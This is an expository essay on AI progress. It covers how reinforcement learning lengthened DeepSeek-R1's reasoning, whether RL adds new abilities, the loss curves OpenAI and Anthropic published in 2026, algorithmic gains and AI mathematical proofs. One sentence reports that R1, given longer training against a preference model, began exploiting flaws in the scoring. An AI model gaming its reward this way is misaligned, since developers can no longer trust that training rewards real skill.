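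Better methods soon matched GPT-4.5's gain without such a large model, at least on Epoch AI's index. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which it sold at a small fraction of GPT-4.5's price and did not train to reason at length. Epoch AI gives it a score of 137.4, about the same as GPT-4.5's. The index combines many tests, so it can hide differences in factual knowledge.

### How reinforcement learning lengthens reasoning

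OpenAI has not published its method for o1 and o3. The best open example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no human-written examples of reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the procedure:

1. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question or a programming task, and an instruction to write its reasoning before its answer.
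2. It writes 16 separate attempts. They differ because the program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities.
3. A simple program scores each attempt. It compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs the code on a set of tests. It also gives credit for the right format, but none for the quality of the reasoning.
4. The training program compares each score with the average of the 16. It then adjusts the parameters to make every token in the better attempts more probable and every token in the worse ones less probable.
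5. The model moves on to new problems and repeats the process.

The size of each adjustment depends on

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is the attempt's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 scores. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each correct attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one. If only one attempt is correct, its A is almost +4, so rare successes have a large effect. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that problem. Two further terms in the formula limit how much the model can change in one step and how far it can drift from an earlier version of itself.

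R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 attempts per problem, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%.

The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nobody rewarded it for writing more. An attempt that checks a result or tries a second method is more likely to end with the right answer. When it does, training makes all of its tokens more probable, including those that began the check. Over many steps, the model comes to check its work and start again regularly. At one stage of training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common at points where the model reconsidered its work. Longer reasoning also eases the limit set by a fixed number of layers.

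DeepSeek also raised the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps, and both accuracy and average answer length jumped at that point.

All this took far less computation than pretraining. The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining. If every one of R1-Zero's attempts had run to the longer limit, which is a large overestimate, writing them and training on them would have taken about 10²³ operations by the same kind of calculation, or roughly 3% of the pretraining total.

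R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To train the released model, R1, DeepSeek added readable examples, other kinds of text and rewards based on human preferences. These additions made R1 far better at following instructions and general conversation, but its AIME score rose only to 79.8%.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

R1-Zero's improvement might mean it had learned to solve new problems, or had become more consistent at solving problems its base model could already solve occasionally. To find out which, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct.

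If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds 1% of the time therefore has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises its success rate from 1% to 60% adds 59 percentage points to its chance of success with one attempt, but only about 8 points with 256 attempts. Training that teaches the model to solve a problem it could never solve before should improve both chances.

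In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
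| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The trained model did far better with one attempt per problem, but the base model solved more problems with 256 attempts, and its lead grew as training continued. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in models of up to 32 billion parameters and in mathematics, programming and visual problems. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On one group of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

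The paper concludes that reinforcement learning, at least as then practised, makes models more reliable at what their base model can already do but doesn't extend what they can do. It attributes this to the huge number of different texts a language model can write. Random exploration among so many is hopeless, so the model has to explore near what it already tends to write. Attempts that stray far from this are usually nonsense and score zero. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go without human games, had far fewer options at each move and could discover strategies from scratch.

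DeepSeek's own account partly supports this. Guo and colleagues note that their base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and on some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. They think this training let the model produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen.

#### Lucky answers

Some of the base models' success when given many attempts may be luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would include the right answer for about 64% of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that a model could guess and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest ones that remained. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model had at least one for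 four of six. Programming problems are better evidence because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

One of their published examples shows how hard this is to judge. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the items it lists. The base model first gets a negative number, writes that this is impossible and starts again. Its second attempt ends in a contradiction, and its third gives the correct answer, 73. The example supports the claim that base models can already check their own work. But in the final calculation the model adds four numbers and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds two others and gets 805 instead of 905, and the answer is correct only because these errors cancel out. The method is right, but a marker who read every line would not accept the solution, and a model that makes such slips will seldom get through a longer problem.

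#### Why reliability matters on long problems

Sampling many answers from a model helps only someone who can recognize the right one. A mathematician with a proof checker or a programmer with good tests can do this, but most people asking a question cannot. For them, a model that is right once in 256 attempts can't answer the question in practice.

The distinction between new and more reliable abilities also becomes less clear on longer problems. Suppose a task has ten independent parts, and a base model solves each with a probability of 5%. It will complete the whole task about once in ten trillion attempts. A trained model that solves each part 80% of the time will complete it in about 11% of attempts. Training has only made the model more reliable on each part, but completing the whole task looks like a new ability because no practical number of attempts would reveal it in the base model.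 Most of the problems that Yue and colleagues used are short enough for a base model to solve occasionally, so their experiments could not show this effect well.

#### Longer training and easier first problems

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning could take a model beyond what its base model can do. Their run had 450 steps, while R1-Zero's had 10,400. When they increased the attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, the trained model did somewhat better when tested with many attempts, but the base model still overtook it.

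Later in 2025, researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and science questions. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed in every attempt. But it showed no such gain on some mathematics tests, much as Yue and colleagues would expect. The starting model had probably been trained on a lot of competition mathematics and few of the puzzles, which left more room for improvement on the puzzles.

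*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disputes the limit, and proposes a curriculum to overcome it. A curriculum usually means training on easier problems before harder ones. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 will contain no success 99.8% of the time, and the formula for A shows that the model will then learn nothing from the group. Training on easier problems of the same kind first could raise the success rate enough for learning to begin.

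Training on a stronger model's written reasoning, known as *distillation*, gets past the limit more easily. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its own base model at every number of attempts. The new reasoning patterns came from R1, which has a much larger base model. Distillation is closer than reinforcement learning to what the 2021 forecast meant by "more training", because the model is again learning to predict text, but that text exists only because of an earlier round of reinforcement learning.

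The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original study's title suggests. Short reinforcement learning runs on familiar kinds of problems mostly make models more reliable. Longer runs can add some ability on tasks the base model has barely practised, though most examples so far are of small models solving puzzles.

### How the returns scale

The experiment by Yue and colleagues also shows that returns can fall quickly when there are few problems to learn from. The first 150 steps raised the score on new problems by 15 points, the next 150 by 2, and the last 150 by about 1. The score on the training problems kept rising by 8 or 9 points with every 150 steps, which means much of the later training taught the model those particular problems. R1-Zero had about 200,000 problems and went through them only 1.6 times, which helps explain why it could train usefully for so much longer.

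At larger scale, the best public comparison is between o1 and o3. When OpenAI released o3, it said it had increased both reinforcement learning compute and reasoning time about tenfold. The base models had nearly the same loss. o3 scored 6.5 points higher than o1 on Anthropic's index and 4.5 points higher on Epoch AI's, which corresponds to about one doubling of task length. Two models can't establish a scaling law, and OpenAI may have improved its methods too. But the result resembles the scaling laws for pretraining, in that each further gain requires multiplying the compute.

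If so, reinforcement learning looked so much better than pretraining in 2025 partly because it started from a low level of spending. A tenfold increase is cheap when reinforcement learning costs a few percent as much as pretraining, but very expensive once the two cost about the same. GPT-4.5's gain of 8 to 10 points is no smaller than the gain from o1 to o3, but OpenAI probably paid much more for it.

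The speed-up in capability scores in 2024 gives some support to the idea of a single large step. However, Epoch AI estimates that the speed-up began in April, five months before the first reasoning model came out, so either the date is imprecise or something else contributed. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues that the change came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025. At both companies, progress was steady before the change and steady at about twice the pace afterwards.

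nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's change may also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which would mean that each company got the same one-time increase in speed. The competing explanation is that AI agents had begun to speed up Anthropic's research. These imply different futures, because a faster research process could keep accelerating, but the scores alone can't separate them.

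### Why the base model still matters

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that the model makes. If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts has less than a 2% chance of containing a success. If pretraining raises the success rate to one in twenty, the chance is 56%. A modest improvement in the base model can therefore let it learn from a problem that previously gave it almost no successes to reinforce.

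According to a Chinese news report, 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, OpenAI's Pachocki linked GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 to effective written reasoning, and linked that reasoning to the o-series. On this view, o1 could not have come from a base model like GPT-3.5's, however much reinforcement learning OpenAI had used. The claim is plausible, but nobody has publicly tested it at that scale. Reinforcement learning does help much smaller models on easier problems. Yue and colleagues used it to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a standard set of competition problems from 34.5% to over 74%.

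Kaplan thinks companies could substitute one kind of training for the other to some extent. If an agreement limited pretraining, they would have an incentive to apply more reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models. o3 shows that this can work, since it outscored GPT-4.5, which has a clearly better base. How far this can go is unknown, because a weak base model eventually runs out of problems it can solve even occasionally.

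Reinforcement learning produced the larger improvement in this comparison. Yudkowsky's forecast, read naturally, leaves it out. But reinforcement learning relied on whatever the base model had learned from earlier increases in size and data.

### Many written steps and the 2021 outcomes

A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens to answer one question resembles the last of the three outcomes Yudkowsky considered, in which a shallow system succeeds by having a great many thoughts. R1-Zero shows some signs of this. Its accuracy jumped when DeepSeek allowed longer attempts, and rose another 9 points when DeepSeek took the most common answer from 16 attempts. It also needed millions of scored attempts to become reliable, whereas Yudkowsky expected a deep thinker to succeed in fields where nobody can supply that much practice.

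Reinforcement learning also works best where a machine can reject bad attempts. Guo and colleagues gave R1 little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing each attempt took too long, and R1 improved little on DeepSeek-V3 there. For open-ended writing they had no reliable automatic score, so they used another model's predictions of what people would prefer. They did this only for the last 400 steps, because with longer training R1 began to exploit flaws in the scoring. Producing a science paper involves both slow tests and the lack of a reliable automatic score.

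Other evidence fits quantity less well. R1-Zero needed an automatic checker during training but not when it answered questions afterwards. The trained model could find some of its own mistakes and change its approach, rather than only generate attempts for something else to filter. Its rewards came from mathematics, programming and logic, yet it also scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. This suggests that checking and revising carry over to other subjects, although the test uses multiple-choice questions with known answers.

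The benchmarks of 2025 could not show whether such a system is deep or shallow, because competition problems can usually be solved by combining known methods well, without a new concept. Open problems in mathematics are a better test, because a model can't have seen their solutions in training, and a computer can still check a formal proof.

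## The loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the losses of their base models, going back to their first chatbots. Pachocki released OpenAI's figures on 22 November, and Kaplan released Anthropic's on 4 December. Until then, outsiders could test scaling laws only on small models or on models that anyone could download. Pachocki and Kaplan were mainly discussing limits on AI development, but their figures also show how much pretraining improved at the two companies, and when.

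### OpenAI's curve

The table gives OpenAI's losses, all measured on the same unseen code. For each loss L, the last column gives e^(−L), the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens.

| Base model | Date | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
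| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3, released in February 2026. GPT-5.5, released in April, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so most of the fall to 0.761 came in the next seven months.

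The gain from 40% to 47% per token multiplies over a passage. The difference between the losses of 0.904 and 0.761 is 0.143, so each token becomes e^0.143, or about 1.15, times as probable on average. A typical passage of 100 tokens becomes e^14.3, or about 1.6 million, times as probable. That factor is large mostly because the passage is long. The same improvement makes a ten-token passage only about four times as probable.

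The average also doesn't show where the improvement happened. A loss of 0.761 could mean that the model became 15% better on every token, or that it stayed the same on 95 of the 100 and became about 17 times better on the other five, for instance by giving them a probability of 17% instead of 1%. In a computer program, those five could be the tokens that depend on understanding what the program is for. The model might then have gained a new ability, whereas a 15% improvement on every token would only refine what it could already do.

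METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Cotra and Denain report that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The fall from 0.904 to 0.761 would take six and a half years at the old rate and 11 months at the new one. METR left the internal model out of the fit because the earlier points are all released models.

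The factor of seven is uncertain because the fit uses only 13 models, few of which came out after the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten, depending on the method used to fit the trend.

### Anthropic's curve

The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1, in March 2023, to 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus a year later and 0.279 for the Sonnet models of 2024 and early 2025. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, reached 0.237. The best of three unreleased models, from November, has a loss of 0.225, according to 机器之心.

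Anthropic's figures cannot be compared with OpenAI's. Comparing them directly would suggest that Claude 1 predicts text far better than GPT-6.2 Astra. The two companies use different test texts, and some text is much easier to predict. They also split text into tokens differently. If the scores for all the tokens in a passage add up to 90, the loss is 0.90 when the passage is split into 100 tokens and 0.75 when it is split into 120.

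OpenAI's loss fell by 26% over the whole period and Anthropic's by 28%, but these percentages aren't directly comparable because each text has its own floor, like the E in DeepMind's formula. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.6, going from 0.904 to 0.761 would remove almost half of the loss that a better model could eliminate. If it were 0.3, the same change would remove less than a quarter. Neither company has published an estimate of its floor.

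We can still compare each company's recent losses with its earlier ones. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then about twice as fast, at 0.043 a year, from Mythos Preview to the November internal model. But this comparison mixes released and unreleased models, and a company's unreleased models are usually ahead of those it sells. METR sees some acceleration at Anthropic in 2026, though less clearly than at OpenAI. METR suggests this is partly because Anthropic's loss was still falling before 2026, when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

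### Why the capability indices did not speed up as well

If a lower loss makes a model more capable, capability scores should rise faster when loss falls seven times as fast. METR found no such change in early 2026 in either Epoch AI's index or its own METR Capability Index.

Anthropic's index, the AECI, shows the same thing for OpenAI's models. In the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points, or about 24 a year, while the loss hardly changed. In the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose by 27 points, from 149 to 176.4, or about 17 a year, while the loss fell by 0.141, a large improvement. The slower gain in the second period doesn't show that pretraining contributed nothing, because the first period included the move to reasoning models, which was unusually productive.

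Anthropic's models improved faster on the AECI, but it is not clear that their loss also fell faster. On METR's graph, the AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year, roughly twice the earlier rate. dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a one-time jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. The graph includes too few models to tell which description is right.

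In a research note of 5 December, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR offered a possible explanation for the gap at OpenAI. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token. On the tests behind the indices, a model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so its score also depends on how well it uses them. They suggest that OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of tokens in 2024 and 2025, and mainly in prediction in 2026. If gains from better prediction replaced those from better use of tokens, the index would keep rising at a steady rate even though the loss had started to fall quickly. Techkoll points out that this explanation is a hypothesis and that METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

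Tests that forbid written reasoning give some evidence that GPT-6 Astra is a better predictor. Models cannot improve their answers on these tests by writing extra tokens, so a better predictor should stand out more, and GPT-6 Astra's scores did rise by an unusually large amount. Its looped layers may have caused part of that rise.

An index might also miss an acceleration because ten points at the bottom of its scale may not mean the same increase in ability as ten at the top. Another possible reason is that the newest models score near the maximum on some of the hardest tests, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models work out unfamiliar games.

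### Whether the acceleration is real

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible.

One possible cause is the new *tokeniser*, the program that cuts text into tokens, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. It has about twice as many possible tokens as the old one. If it cuts the same code into fewer, longer tokens, the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. This could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem, but OpenAI may not have done this.

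OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small. This affects the differences between models less than the losses themselves, because every model is tested on the same code and an unusually difficult file raises all their losses together. A small set can still be unrepresentative. If later models trained on other parts of OpenAI's code, or on code with a similar style, they would have lower losses on this test without having improved much elsewhere.

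Even ordinary training decisions could have this effect. Raschka cites choosing how much code to include in the training text as an example of the unglamorous pretraining research that still brings gains. More code would improve results on a test made of code, perhaps at the expense of other subjects. Researchers who measured loss on 546 kinds of English text and code found that a model trained on one broad collection can fit most kinds well but some surprisingly badly, so loss on one test set is a weak guide to loss on others.

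Kaplan points out that near the end of training, a developer can change how quickly the adjustments to the parameters shrink, or add a second training goal, and that either change can make the loss look worse without harming the finished model. If OpenAI made such a change in early 2026, it could explain part of the break.

Some of the fall in OpenAI's loss is very probably real, though the exact factor of seven is less certain. Anthropic's loss also fell in 2026, on a different test set, and GPT-6 Astra's gains without written reasoning are further evidence that the fall is real.

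Methods may have improved before 2026 even though the curve was flat, because a company can use better methods to make either a stronger model or an equally strong one that costs less to run. GPT-4o had about the same loss as GPT-4, but OpenAI sold it for a small fraction of the price. If OpenAI used its improvements to lower costs until late 2025 and to lower loss afterwards, the curve would bend sharply even if research continued at the same pace.

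### Larger runs and two years of research

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that publicly known events explain most of the break. By this account, OpenAI failed for about two years to get larger pretraining runs to work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described a model with the code name Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that a very large run takes three or four. OpenAI would have had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply the research it had accumulated and enlarge its runs several times, using computing capacity it had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, only that other explanations should have to beat it.

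A rough calculation shows that the account is plausible. By the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, lowering the loss from 0.904 to 0.761 takes (0.904/0.761)^20, or about 31, times the compute. Better methods can account for part of that factor, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this requirement had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace it would fall by a factor of eight in two years, and OpenAI would have needed only about four times GPT-4o's compute.

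GPT-4.5 is a problem for this calculation. If it used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, as Karpathy's remark implied, the law predicts that the loss would fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to about 0.81, but it fell only to 0.876. If every tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by the same amount, about 0.034, getting from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra would take more than three further tenfold increases, or over a thousand times GPT-4.5's compute. That is far more than anyone could have used by November 2026.

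So either the GPT-4.5 run went badly, or most of the improvement in 2026 came from better methods. gw's account of OpenAI's pretraining trouble supports the first possibility. The law was also fitted to ordinary web text with much smaller models, so it may not hold for OpenAI's code. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would resolve much of this uncertainty, but OpenAI has not published that chart.

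### Help from AI in research

By 2026, AI agents were writing much of the leading companies' code, and faster research could have lowered the loss faster. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI sped up engineering by 1.6 times but overall AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the researchers' work, and research also needs computing time for experiments. METR's *Notes* include a higher estimate by Thomas Kwa. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, and Kwa argued in July 2026 that this plausibly made its researchers more than twice as productive.

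Neither estimate is nearly large enough to explain a sevenfold change. If the yearly drop in loss were proportional to the pace of research, doubling that pace would raise the drop from 0.022 to 0.044, not to 0.156.

The timing doesn't fit AI help well either. A model that came out in February or March 2026 depended on research and training decisions from months earlier, when agents were weaker. dprkay expects a fairly long delay between the arrival of a better model and its effect on the next ones. AI help is a more plausible explanation for the later part of the curve, from GPT-5.5 to the internal model, but larger training runs could also explain it.

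### How much better methods contributed

Anthropic's compute figures are stronger evidence than anything OpenAI released that methods have improved. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, many far fewer. They included models that were the most capable in the world when they came out. GPT-4.5 probably used about 2 × 10²⁶ operations and scores 137 on the AECI. The Claude models released from June 2026 onwards score 170 to 179.

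Reasoning training accounts for part of that difference, but the loss improved as well. By the 2020 law, lowering the loss from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.279 to Fable 5.2's 0.237 would take about 26 times the compute. If Fable 5.2 was among the models that stayed under 10²⁶, compute alone could explain the gain only if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had used less than 4 × 10²⁴, a fifth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. That seems unlikely for one of the best models of 2024.

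Kaplan concludes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability and that training compute is now a much poorer guide to a model's ability than loss is. He thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run. This is a striking view from Kaplan and McCandlish, who led the 2020 work that persuaded OpenAI to build GPT-3. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies also use it for experiments, for generating text to train other models, and for reinforcement learning.

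Open-weight models show the same effect in more detail because their designs are public. The compute figures below use the rule 6 × parameters × tokens, and the index is Epoch AI's.

| Model | Layers | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 96 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ | no score |
| Llama 2-70B (2023) | 80 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 113.6 |
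| Llama 3-8B (2024) | 32 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 116.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 61 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |

Meta's Llama 3-8B has 32 layers and Llama 2-70B has 80. They used similar amounts of compute, yet the smaller, newer model scores at least as well. DeepSeek-V3 scores 7 points higher than the original GPT-4 with about a sixth of its estimated compute, and it has only 61 layers, fewer than GPT-3. None of these improvements came from adding layers. The scores also reflect any training after pretraining, and the two Llama models' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the table can't give an exact rate of progress.

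A public contest gives a cleaner measurement at small scale. Since May 2024, participants have competed to train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss as fast as possible on the same hardware. By late 2025, they had cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. The third record introduced Muon, a new way of adjusting the parameters, and the 58th changed how pairs of attention heads work. METR has used the contest to separate people's contributions from those of AI agents. The list of records includes only the ideas that worked, and some of those may not help a model thousands of times larger.

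*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, and larger training runs and spending on data for the rest. This is one observer's judgement, but the Anthropic figures fit it better than they fit the view that most progress comes from size.

### Whether the architecture stayed fixed

Yudkowsky imagined a GPT-5 with the same architecture as GPT-3. The models behind the 2026 loss curves still pass tokens through a stack of layers with attention and learn by predicting the next token, but developers have changed almost every part of the design.

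The largest change is the *mixture of experts*. GPT-3 uses all of its parameters on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers replace their one large network with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small part of the layer, the router, scores every expert, and only the highest-scoring ones process the token. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 such experts in most of its layers, and the router picks eight of them. One more expert processes every token. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It can store far more than a 37-billion-parameter model of the old design, with a similar amount of computation per token.

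Attention has changed too. To generate each new token, GPT-3 uses numbers that each attention head has stored for every earlier token, which take up a lot of memory in a long text. Newer designs share these numbers among several heads, compress them, or use only selected earlier tokens. These changes barely improve the loss on a short passage, but they make it practical to process hundreds of thousands of tokens at once instead of GPT-3's 2,048. Reasoning models depend on this because they generate so much text before answering.

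Other changes, such as the Hyper-Connections and Attention Residuals described earlier, affect how layers connect. GPT-6 Astra, from the generation with the largest fall in loss, reportedly runs some of its layers more than once.

The training text is also very different. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 49 times as much text as GPT-3. Developers now use models to filter out poor pages and to write some of the text, and they include much more code and mathematics. Yudkowsky's phrase "more training" covers the larger amount of text, but it is harder to argue that it covers choosing the text better. Text written by earlier models also brings in some of what those models learned from reinforcement learning.

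Whether the architecture stayed fixed depends on how broadly one defines it. Progress up to 2026 did not require replacing the transformer. The curves don't show whether GPT-3's exact design would have kept improving at this rate, because neither company built a larger GPT-3. Yudkowsky's forecast, as he worded it, is closer to a claim about that exact design, and nobody has published a run that tests it at the scale of 2026. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of the drop to 0.761 came from design changes, and in its summary it credits years of work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

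### Forecasting abilities from the loss

Anthropic's unreleased models help test whether models with lower loss are more capable. The table compares each one with a released model that has a higher loss. It pairs the August and September models with models released in the same month, which removes much of the effect of better reinforcement learning over time. It pairs the November model with Fable 5.2, the best released model.

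| Released model | Loss | AECI | Internal model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The model with the lower loss scored higher each time, but loss predicted the scores themselves poorly. The gain ranged from 1.2 points for the August model to 6.9 for the November one, although the difference in loss was almost the same. Fable 5.2 also scored 3.6 points more than the August internal model, which had nearly the same loss. The internal models may have had less later training than the released ones, which would make the effect of loss look smaller than it is.

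Earlier research similarly found that, within one family of models trained on the same text, loss predicted scores on 74 BIG-bench tasks better than parameter count or training compute did. The link between loss and scores weakens when the training text changes, and Krajewski and colleagues got more accurate predictions by estimating scores directly from compute.

Even the subject of the test text doesn't reliably show where a model will improve. OpenAI measures loss on code, but Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software engineering suggest that the company's newest models haven't gained most in programming. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The lower loss may reflect a general improvement that reinforcement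 learning then directed towards mathematics.

Pachocki went further by matching particular losses with abilities, and linked a loss near 0.76 to solving open mathematical problems. gw infers from the labels on Pachocki's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same base, solved one of the most prominent of these problems. A threshold is a reasonable idea, since Du and colleagues found that exam scores stayed at chance until the loss reached a certain level. But they compared over 30 models with the same design and training text, whereas Pachocki had only one or two base models near 0.76, which also had more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning than earlier models. OpenAI had already announced, when it launched the earlier GPT-6 Astra, that the model had helped to solve long-standing problems.

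A better test would give base models with losses of, for example, 0.90, 0.83 and 0.76 the same reinforcement learning and reasoning time, then try them on the same open problems. OpenAI has suitable base models but has published no such comparison. Outsiders can't run this test with Claude, because no one knows which Anthropic loss corresponds to 0.76 on OpenAI's code.

Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is nearly right, though OpenAI did use much smaller models to predict GPT-4's final loss and its score on a set of programming problems. It could predict the score because the smaller models already solved some of the problems. Nobody seems to have predicted the loss at which a model would first solve an open problem when no smaller model had solved any.

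People had the same dispute about GPT-3. In a forum discussion, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, one participant estimated that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of ordinary progress and found that unimpressive. Another replied that its impact had "nothing whatsoever to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank", a standard test text of the time. Both could be right, because GPT-3's loss improved modestly and predictably, but the model also gained an ability to learn from examples that was not apparent from the loss.

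Yudkowsky's point undermines confident forecasts of failure as much as forecasts of success. If no one could tell in advance what a model would do at a loss of 0.76, then no one can use loss to rule out that it will write correct science papers at 0.70. Pachocki reported a loss of 0.732 for the internal model without listing what it would be able to do.

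## Mathematical proofs by AI, 2025 to 2026

As of 2024, no AI had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Contestants get nine hours over two days to solve six problems worth seven points each. The table shows how AI progressed from that contest to problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

| Date | Result | System |
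|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 28 of 42 points at the Olympiad (silver) | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, built for mathematics by Google DeepMind |
| July 2025 | 35 of 42 points (gold) | General-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| April 2026 | A new proof about Ramsey numbers | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| May 2026 | Erdős's unit distance problem | An OpenAI language model |
| July 2026 | 42 of 42 points | Several AI systems |
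| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem, with an outside force | An unreleased OpenAI model |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis; Navier–Stokes without a force | AI models working with mathematicians |
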